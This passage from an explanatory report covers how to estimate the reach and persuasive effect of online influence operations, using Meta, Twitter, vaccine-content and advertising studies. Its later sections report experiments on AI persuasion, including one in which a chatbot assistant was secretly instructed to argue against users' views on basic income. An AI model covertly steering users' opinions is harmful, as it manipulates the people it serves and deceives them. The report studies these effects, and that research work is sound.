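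These percentages come from volunteers who let the researchers combine their survey answers with their Facebook activity, and who were not representative of Facebook's users. A small share of posts could still have a large effect, because one striking false story might stay with a reader longer than hundreds of routine posts. But anyone who claims the networks were influential must explain how three posts in a thousand could have outweighed the rest.

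Even before they saw the content, the people reached were older and more conservative than other users, spent more time on Facebook, and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Two of the profit-seeking networks had reached enough volunteers for Appel and colleagues to compare those who had seen the content with those who had not. Those who had seen it were worse at telling true statements from false ones, but the difference largely disappeared after the team adjusted for characteristics measured beforehand, such as political views and media habits. The team concluded that their data could not show whether the networks had any effect, because unmeasured differences between the groups might still hide an effect or create the appearance of one.

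The study has other limits, most of which make its totals too low. Meta could count only the networks it caught, and it had not kept all the data on those. An informal group within the company picked out the profit-seeking networks and may have missed some. The totals exclude users under 18 and everyone who saw only a network's comments, and Rally Forge relied heavily on comments. Outside researchers can't check whether the records are complete. Several authors worked for Meta, including Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale. However, three academics had the final say over the text, and Meta had agreed not to require approval before publication.

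The data also predate the spread of generative AI. A network can now publish many more posts for the same money, but the largest networks in 2020 depended on strangers to reshare their content, and publishing more does not guarantee more reshares. AI could raise reach considerably if it helps operators find material people want to share. We can't tell from the 2020 figures whether it does, so they are better used to show how reach works than to predict the size of an audience today.

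### How audience figures are checked

Broadcasters and advertisers have dealt with the difference between views and people for decades, usually by combining panels with server logs. For a panel, a measurement company recruits people and records what they watch. The company knows who they are, but a panel of a few thousand includes too few viewers of any small channel to measure its audience well. A server log records every request for a page or video, but it identifies devices or accounts rather than people.

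Comparing server counts with panel data can expose large errors. In 2007 comScore, a measurement company that sells panel data, found that about 31 per cent of American internet users had deleted their cookies within a month. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, so a site would count someone who had deleted them as a new visitor. comScore estimated that server counts of unique visitors could be up to two and a half times too high. A company with both sources can correct for this. If a log shows a million devices and panel members use an average of 1.6 devices each, the best estimate is 625,000 people, provided that few people share a device.

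Advertisers also set minimum conditions for a view. The Media Rating Council's standard for a "viewable" display advertisement requires at least half of its pixels to be on screen for one continuous second, or two seconds for video. That is much stricter than the quarter of a second in the Facebook study, so some of the 37 million users may have scrolled past the only network post they were shown. Even the stricter standard doesn't measure whether anyone looked. In 2025, the Council and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, published guidelines on measuring attention. The methods include eye-tracking, physiological measurements, surveys, and signals such as scrolling or turning on sound.

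Outside audits became more pressing after Facebook admitted to a series of errors in 2016. For about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos, because it divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds instead of by everyone who started the video. Suppose 100 people start a clip, 40 leave after one second and 60 stay for twelve. The total is 760 seconds, so the true average is 7.6 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 12.7, which is 67 per cent too high. Facebook told one large advertising agency that the real overstatement was probably between 60 and 80 per cent.

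That November, Facebook disclosed a second error, the one analysts of influence operations are most likely to repeat. It had calculated a summary figure for the reach of Facebook pages over 7 or 28 days by adding up the daily figures, counting people again each day they came back. The corrected figures were on average 33 per cent lower for 7 days and 55 per cent lower for 28. The following year, Facebook agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council.

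Data that platforms prepare for researchers can be wrong too. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that a large dataset Facebook had given academics did not match the company's published list of widely viewed content. Facebook then acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Giglietto found the mistake because he could compare the dataset with a second source, which researchers can seldom do with the figures in a takedown report.

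Asking people what they have seen is a poor substitute for logs. The political scientist Markus Prior compared survey answers about watching American network news with audience ratings, and reported in 2009 that the surveys overstated the audience threefold on average and as much as eightfold in some groups. A 2021 review by Douglas Parry, Brittany Davidson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the digital media use people reported and the use their devices logged.

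Memory is even less reliable for single false stories. After the 2016 election, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow asked Americans whether they remembered seeing various fake headlines. On average, about 15 per cent said they remembered a fake headline that had circulated, and about 14 per cent said they remembered one that the researchers had made up. A survey about exposure to an operation should therefore include invented items of the same kind, and subtract the rate at which people claim to remember them from the rate for the real items.

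### The most-engaged and the most-viewed posts

The public can compare a ranking by engagement with a ranking by audience for one group of posts. In 2020, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose began publishing a daily list of the ten Facebook posts with links that got the most reactions, comments and shares. Conservative commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino often dominated the list. Facebook objected that it measured engagement and that most people saw quite different things.

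In August 2021 the company published its first list of the most widely viewed content, covering April to June. YouTube was the most-viewed website, and the most-viewed link led to a site where people could book former players of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team. Political commentators were largely absent from the top of the list.

The lists differ partly because Roose ranked individual posts from public pages, while Facebook counted everyone who had seen a link, whoever posted it. Still, the contrast is consistent with partisan posts drawing many reactions from a committed minority. An analyst who treats a network's most-liked posts as its most important may be studying the ones its supporters enjoyed most.

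Facebook also had a stake in the comparison. The New York Times soon revealed that the company had prepared a report for the previous quarter but held it back. The most-viewed link in that report, seen by nearly 54 million people, was a news story about a doctor who had died after receiving a Covid-19 vaccine. A most-viewed list is better evidence of exposure than a most-engaged list, but relying on it is unwise when the company alone decides which quarters to publish.

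### What outside researchers can obtain

Researchers lost two widely used data sources when X withdrew free access to its research data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool behind Roose's list, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta and TikTok now run research libraries for approved applicants, which include view counts for public posts. These counts are more useful than likes and shares, but adding them up gives the number of views rather than the number of people who saw the posts.

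Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides two further routes to platform data. The first covers data that is already public, and applicants send their requests straight to the platform. According to the Irish media regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to elections and public debate.

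Reach and frequency fall under the second route, for data that only the platform holds. This route is open to vetted researchers, who must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to check first whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Applicants who want to estimate reach should find this easy to answer, since no public count shows how many different people saw a set of posts.

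The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on each application. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). In August 2026, the EU added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to the services covered, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). In principle, researchers could now ask OpenAI for data on its chatbot's answers about a false story.

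The second route has produced little so far. It opened on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025), and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference talk that regulators had not yet approved any, according to Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). She also said that the catalogues platforms have to publish of the data they hold are superficial, so applicants often have to guess what to ask for.

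In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes its rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied as soon as the official portal opened and got its answer nearly four months later, on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof that the team members were vetted researchers and independent of commercial interests.

A good request would name the posts and ask how many different accounts saw at least one of them. If the platform gives reach only for each post separately, the researcher still has to guess the overlap. The request should also ask how many accounts saw one post, two to five, and more than five, to reveal any concentration like that which Meta's data showed in 2020. Separate figures for views from the network's own accounts and views from reshares would show whether the content had spread beyond its regular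 audience. Weller pointed out that researchers must apply to each platform separately, so even successful applications may leave the overlap between platforms unknown.

University researchers can also apply for the anonymised data behind the 2020 study, to check its results or do other research on elections. They cannot use these data to measure a current campaign, but they could use them to test a method for estimating reach, since the true reach is known.

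Donated data can show how much the audiences of different platforms overlap. Under European data protection law, users can ask a platform for a copy of its records on them and pass the file to researchers, and some volunteers install software that records what appears on their screens. Researchers can then tell when the same person saw a clip on both TikTok and Instagram. However, volunteers are rarely typical of the public, and most of them will never have seen a given operation. In the 2020 study, only two of 49 networks were seen by at least 500 of the nearly 73,000 participants in the final weeks before the election. A network that just missed that threshold would have had about seven viewers in a sample of 1,000 donors.

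## Estimating what exposure did to people

An analyst who has estimated that a campaign reached two million people still has to find out whether it changed any minds. Analysts can rarely run an experiment on a campaign that is already over, so most take an effect size from a study that measured how similar content affected similar people, and apply it to their estimated audience.

Anyone comparing studies needs to check the unit first. One study may report that support for a policy rose by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, another that 10 per cent more people supported it, and another that opinion moved by 0.1 standard deviations, which measures the shift relative to how much people's answers normally vary. Average support could rise by 10 points on a scale because everyone's view shifted a little, without anyone moving from opposition to support.

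Economists often use the persuasion rate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines it as the share of people who act because of a message, among those who would not have acted without it. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing two groups:

persuasion rate = (difference in behaviour ÷ difference in share exposed) ÷ share who would not have acted anyway

Suppose 33 per cent of people vote for a candidate in towns that receive a television channel, and 30 per cent do so in similar towns that don't. If everyone in the first group of towns watches the channel, the persuasion rate is 0.03 / 0.70, or about 4 per cent. If only 40 per cent watch, the same difference gives a rate of almost 11 per cent.

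An estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on assumed reach. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how politicians' use of blame on Twitter affects the number of donors in a county. The persuasion rate is 0.94 per cent if the messages could have reached everyone there, and about 9.45 per cent if they could have reached only a tenth. Anyone applying such a rate to another campaign has to define reach as the original study did.

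### Russian accounts on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied people who came across a real influence operation, run by a Russian troll farm before the 2016 American election. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April and late October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's own list to identify those from Russian accounts.

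In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Over the whole eight months, one per cent of respondents received 70 per cent of the exposures to these posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

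These figures describe what people could have seen if they had read everything in their timelines. The most exposed one per cent of the sample is about 15 people. If exposure was as concentrated in the last month as in the whole period, they averaged roughly 280 Russian posts a day in their timelines, and the other respondents averaged just over one. Hardly anybody reads 280 posts a day from one source, so the most exposed people probably missed most of them.

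Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between users having these posts in their timeline and changes in their opinions, perceived polarisation or voting. They estimated the change in Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, a tiny shift towards Hillary Clinton, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

That result rules out a large average effect, but not a small one. The upper end of the interval corresponds to about a dozen of the 1,496 respondents switching to Trump. An effect on a few people could also be too small to detect in the average. If the posts had won over three of the 15 heaviest recipients, a fifth of that group, the average for the whole sample would have moved by only 0.2 points.

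Eady and colleagues ruled out relationships between exposure and opinions larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 outcomes. They mention a large field experiment on issue advertisements that found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, so their study could have missed an effect many times that size.

A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. The upper limit of the interval therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 points in the national margin (0.78 × 2 × 0.21), assuming Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. By comparison, Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points.

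Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period, using two surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They used Twitter's records to identify respondents who had interacted with the agency's accounts (for example, by liking a post or following an account) or had a friend who mentioned one. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, views on policy and the political accounts people followed.

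However, only 44 people in the main comparison had interacted with the accounts for the first time between the surveys, while 1,106 had not interacted with them at all. With a group that small, the study could detect only a fairly large effect. Bail and colleagues then extended the period to cover February 2016 through April 2018, which gave them 213 people who had interacted, 67 of them at least three times. They again found no effect, but for the longer period they could measure only where people placed themselves on a five-point scale of political ideology, which is probably harder to shift than an opinion on one issue.

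The people who interacted most with the agency's accounts were interested in politics and mostly followed accounts from their own side. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* treats this as a flaw in the estimate, because the operation's audience already differed from other users. Bail and colleagues adjusted for several such differences but could not randomly assign exposure. They also excluded independents, who may be easier to influence. An analyst can use the result for another campaign that reached committed partisans, but it is weak evidence about one that reached undecided voters.

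### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Legal political campaigns provide a useful baseline, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. It also reported nine new experiments, which provided ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as existed before and again found an average effect of zero.

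An average of zero can include campaigns that worked. Kalla and Broockman's brief *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017) describes how Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. Timing also matters. Mother Jones, summarising the main study, noted that advertising a few months before an election had a promising effect that wore off by Election Day.

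Anyone who claims that a foreign operation moved a general election by several points therefore has to explain how it did better than professional campaigners who knew the country and could work openly. The baseline is less useful for other outcomes. Most American voters have a party to guide them when they choose a president, but few people outside Ukraine know anything about the port at Mykolaiv, so their existing beliefs are much less likely to make them reject a false video about its destruction.

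### Multiplying persuasion by exposure

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments with viewing data to study Covid-19 vaccine content on Facebook (*Science*, May 2024). Their method suits influence campaigns well because it estimates each post's effect before adding the effects together.

The researchers first measured persuasion. According to VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*, 8,603 Americans in an online survey saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false or misleading items that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to be vaccinated. Seeing a single false or misleading item lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average, but some items had a much larger effect than others. A second experiment ran the same kind of test on 10,122 people with 90 widely shared vaccine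 articles.

Next, the researchers looked for features that predicted an article's effect. Other participants rated how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful. Only this last rating consistently predicted the effect. Once the researchers accounted for the suggestion of harm, whether the headline was false no longer made a significant difference, and a mainstream source did not make a significant difference either.

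They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that people had shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They then weighted each prediction by the link's views:

average effect per user = sum of (views of each link × predicted effect of one view) ÷ number of users

CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary from a University of Minnesota research centre, reports that links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so the average user saw 0.037 flagged links. Multiplying that by the 1.5-point fall in the first experiment gives a fall of 0.056 points in the intention to get vaccinated, close to the 0.05 points that Allen and her co-authors estimated link by link.

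Links that cast doubt on the vaccine but that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged links did. The best-known example is a true Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It topped the most-viewed list that Facebook withheld in 2021, and more than 50 million users saw it. Even if one view had only half the effect of a flagged falsehood, this story alone would have lowered intentions by 0.16 points, about three times as much as all the flagged links together.

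In her doctoral thesis, *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (2024), Allen notes that outright misinformation did more damage per view than accurate but sceptical stories, but mattered less overall because so few people saw it. An investigator who ranked the links by how shocking or false they were would have put the less important group first.

The total of 2.3 points is less certain than the ranking. It may be too high, because the formula gives a fifth sceptical story the same effect as the first, though the effect probably wears off, and because the experiments made people look at the headline. But the data covered only links, and leaving out videos, photos and plain text could make the total too low. The estimate also excludes any rise in intentions from stories favourable to vaccination.

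Estimating vaccinations from intentions requires another assumption. According to VaccineNation, the researchers estimated that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content. A change of 2.3 points among 233 million users would be 5.4 million people, so the estimate assumes that a little over half of the changed intentions changed decisions.

### From AI-written articles to conversations

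The early experiments on AI propaganda used short articles. In December 2021, Josh Goldstein and colleagues ran one with 8,221 Americans, published in 2024 as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, write new ones making the same claims. Among people who read no article, 24 per cent agreed with the claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the originals and 44 per cent of those who read the AI versions.

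AI could write propaganda almost as persuasive as the original at a much lower cost. The gain of about 20 points is not a good estimate of what such an article does online, because participants were shown an article and gave their opinion right afterwards. Many of the claims were also unfamiliar, which left more room to persuade.

By 2025 researchers had largely moved on to studying conversations with chatbots. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that providing a lot of information was one of the most effective strategies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition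 voters about 10 points. The smaller American effect fits the baseline from field experiments, since most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with a human, a persuasive AI or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Three of the experiments measured agreement with British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

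| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

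The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost, and no individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than AI.

AI's main advantage was probably speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong.

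An operation that uses AI to write short replies on X therefore loses much of this advantage. The 13-point figure applies to an operation that gets people into long private chats, but it was measured on volunteers who had agreed to talk for money.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups for another eight weeks.

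One group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants had the normal assistant. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

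| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Average movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals. The covert effect on the index was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the lower end of its interval just reaches zero. For the third outcome, Velez and colleagues treated support for the payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. That estimate is compatible with no effect and with an effect of almost four points.

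The result for the open conversation agrees with Hackenburg's when both are in the same unit. A five-point scale runs from 1 to 5, so 0.49 points is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The figure of 21 is higher because it is based on how many people switched between supporting and not supporting the payment. Comparing 21 with 13 would wrongly suggest that one chatbot was far more persuasive than the other.

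The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the covert campaign, partly because many people never received the covert argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had tried to increase exposure. When only a third had seen a mention after five weeks, they gave all participants an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss.

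The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who encountered the argument because of the instructions. Incomplete exposure therefore accounts for about a factor of two of the difference, and a factor of five remains.

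Weaker messages probably explain part of that. The covert remarks about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. The delay before the survey may also contribute, because participants answered immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert one. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. Who fell into this group depended on what participants chose to discuss, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the effect fades.

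The third of participants whose earlier conversations had the most openings for the argument encountered it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the lowest third, but the persuasive effect was no larger. This is a reason for caution with the vaccine formula, which assumes that every additional view has the full effect.

The experiment may overstate the danger from covert persuasion because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It may also understate the danger, because a determined company could do more than this team did, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. But pushing harder has a drawback, since even with this restrained version, users were more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

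The study concerns a company that controls a chatbot people already use. Operators of fake accounts do not have that advantage, and strangers can ignore or block them. Their replies and comments could have even less influence, unless the operators approach people who are keen to discuss the subject.

### Moving a result from an experiment to a feed

An effect size often changes with the setting, so it helps to list the assumptions behind applying it elsewhere and test them one at a time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) lists them for an intervention that teaches people to recognise misleading arguments, using an effect measured on YouTube in a model of Twitter. The model assumes that the effect is the same on both platforms and lasts a month, that lower susceptibility reduces sharing proportionally, and that the intervention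 doesn't change how much people see.

**Attention.** In a survey experiment, the message fills the screen and the questions follow immediately. In a feed, the same message may be visible for a quarter of a second. If only one view in five gets the attention that a survey participant would give, an effect of 1.5 points per view shrinks to an average of 0.3. The reduction should be larger for long conversations, because few people start them. Velez and colleagues found immigration in 0.3 per cent of conversations on their platform and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people who see content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so an error in reach can easily distort an estimate of impact more than an error in the effect per view.

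**Decay.** When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. The delay before measurement should therefore match the claim. To assess a fake clip that appears the night before an election, an analyst needs only the immediate effect. Most of the immediate effect of a campaign that ended in spring will probably have gone by November.

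**Source labels.** People might discount a message once they know where it came from. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labels identifying messages as AI-generated have not been found to make them less persuasive. Velez and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 which found that chatbots persuaded people less when they seemed politically biased, and that a brief lesson about AI helped people resist persuasion. Influence operations depend on hiding who is behind them, so the most comparable experiment is one that showed participants the same false source the campaign's audience saw. Learning that a video is AI-generated is also different from learning that a foreign government paid for it, so the measured effect of one label should not be used to estimate the effect of the other.

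**Behaviour.** People can change a survey answer without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI can therefore influence a real decision, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than changing one's vote or joining a protest. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the effect had disappeared. The same team cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. Estimating the effect on behaviour by cutting the effect on opinion by a fixed percentage may therefore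 give the wrong answer, even about which of two messages worked better.

None of these studies measured how an AI-generated clip affects people who come across it in their feed. For a single false post on a similarly unfamiliar subject, the vaccine experiments give a reasonable upper estimate, because participants had to look at each item. Field experiments on campaigns suggest a lower estimate near zero when the outcome is a vote in a general election. For accounts that hold conversations, the result for open persuasion belongs at the top of the range and the result for covert persuasion near the bottom. If the upper and lower estimates lead to different decisions, the analyst needs evidence from the campaign's own audience.

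## Testing whether engagement predicts effect

Asking a campaign's audience what it thinks takes time and money, so analysts would save a lot of work if they could use likes, shares or clicks instead. Advertisers want the same shortcut and have tested it more often. The best tests compare engagement with lift, the difference in an outcome between a randomly chosen group that saw a message and a comparable group that did not.

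A proxy may rank messages correctly, so that the post with more likes is also the more persuasive one. It may also indicate the size of the effect, so that an analyst can estimate from 10,000 likes how many people changed their minds. Some proxies rank messages well but estimate effect size poorly, so it matters which of the two a study tested.

### Prentice's condition

Doctors testing a cancer drug want to know whether patients live longer, but finding out can take years, so they often measure whether tumours shrink. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict condition for using such a stand-in, or surrogate. A test of the drug's effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. Statisticians usually write the central requirement as

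W ⊥ Y | S

where W is the treatment, Y is the outcome, S is the surrogate, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. Among patients whose tumours shrank by the same amount, those who took the drug should live as long on average as those who did not. If the drug also damages the heart, its users will die sooner than their tumours suggest, and the condition fails.

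For an influence campaign, W is what the operator did, S is the engagement on the posts and Y is the change in people's opinions. Bots break the condition. Suppose two posts have 10,000 likes each, but 9,000 of the likes on one came from bots the operator paid for. Anyone who knows this will expect that post to have changed fewer minds, so the like count leaves out information that helps predict Y.

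Two experiments found no sign that high engagement numbers are persuasive in themselves. If they were, it would matter less whether the engagement was purchased. *People are persuaded by social media messages, not view numbers* (Grabmeier, 2021) describes a test with YouTube videos for and against e-cigarettes. The displayed view count, either over a million or fewer than 20, did not directly affect how far a video persuaded people. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports that displayed engagement had no significant effect on how credible or shareable people found news headlines, though the numbers may influence people more on a familiar platform than in a survey.

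Private conversation breaks the condition in the opposite way. The AI chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments changed opinions but produced no public likes, so S was zero despite a nonzero Y.

Molenberghs et al. (2002), writing about clinical trials, note that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify. Checking them requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome together, and a researcher who has all three has already measured the effect. The check is therefore useful only for later campaigns that work in the same way.

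### Combining several short-term measures

A single surrogate often misses part of an effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the average final outcome among people with the same short-term results (S) and the same background characteristics (X). Researchers estimate it from a dataset that contains both the short-term results and the final outcome. They then calculate the index for everyone in an experiment that recorded the short-term results but not the final outcome, and compare the treated group's average with the control group's.

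In the simplest version, researchers multiply the effect on each measure by that measure's weight and add up the results. Suppose an experiment finds that an anti-vaccine campaign raises the share of people who search for side effects by 4 percentage points and lowers the share who plan to book an appointment by 2 points. In another dataset, people who searched were 5 points less likely to get vaccinated than similar people who did not, and people who planned to book were 40 points more likely. These differences are the weights, so the predicted effect is 0.04 × (−5) + (−0.02) × 40, or a one-point fall in the vaccination rate.

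The method depends on three assumptions. People must be assigned to the campaign at random, or as good as at random once researchers control for their background. The short-term measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. Otherwise, the index could miss a campaign that put people off vaccination without changing their searches or plans. The link between the measures and the outcome must also be the same in both datasets. This might not hold if one dataset came from before the pandemic, when people may have searched for side effects for different reasons.

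Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme whose results they knew. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to predict them. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the true effect on employment over nine years. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 35 per cent smaller than with the long-term data. Researchers would normally need about 2.4 times as many participants to gain that much precision.

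Job training is a favourable case, because early and later employment are the same kind of outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts from online platforms similarly said they found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. For an influence campaign, the equivalent surrogate is a survey of opinion soon after exposure.

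Early engagement does not always predict even long-term engagement. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues report that such reversals are rare overall, but more common when a change affects the quality of content. Adding cheap AI-generated material may well be such a change.

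People's own characteristics can also bias the index. Someone with a lot of free time uses a platform heavily this week and next year, whatever the platform changes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such hidden causes leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects, and that a change could even raise short-term engagement while reducing the number of people who stay. In politics, a committed partisan likes the party's posts and also votes for the party. With an index built from ordinary data, researchers would count votes the party already had as an effect of the likes.

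### What advertisers have found

Before 2015, eBay's ordinary statistics made its search advertisements look very profitable, since people who clicked on them often bought something afterwards. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large field experiments and found that the returns were a fraction of those estimates. Advertisements next to searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, because nearly all the people who would have clicked on them used the free link to eBay instead. For other search terms, they found that advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

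eBay's result does not hold for every company. In *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, Goette, Coviello and Gneezy ran a similar test with the car-shopping site Edmunds.com, which lost more than half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising. Clicks on similar advertisements can therefore be valuable to one company and nearly worthless to another. As with eBay, clicks are worth little to an influence operation if they come from people who were already looking for its message.

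Detailed records of who saw what do not solve this problem. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) used 15 randomised experiments on Facebook to check estimates that compared people who had seen an advertisement with similar people who had not. In half of the studies, the estimated rise in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method the researchers used. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the exercise with many more experiments. The median error for purchases was 62 percentage points, while the median true rise was 6 per cent. Platforms choose whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so a comparison between viewers and non-viewers also measures how well the platform predicts.

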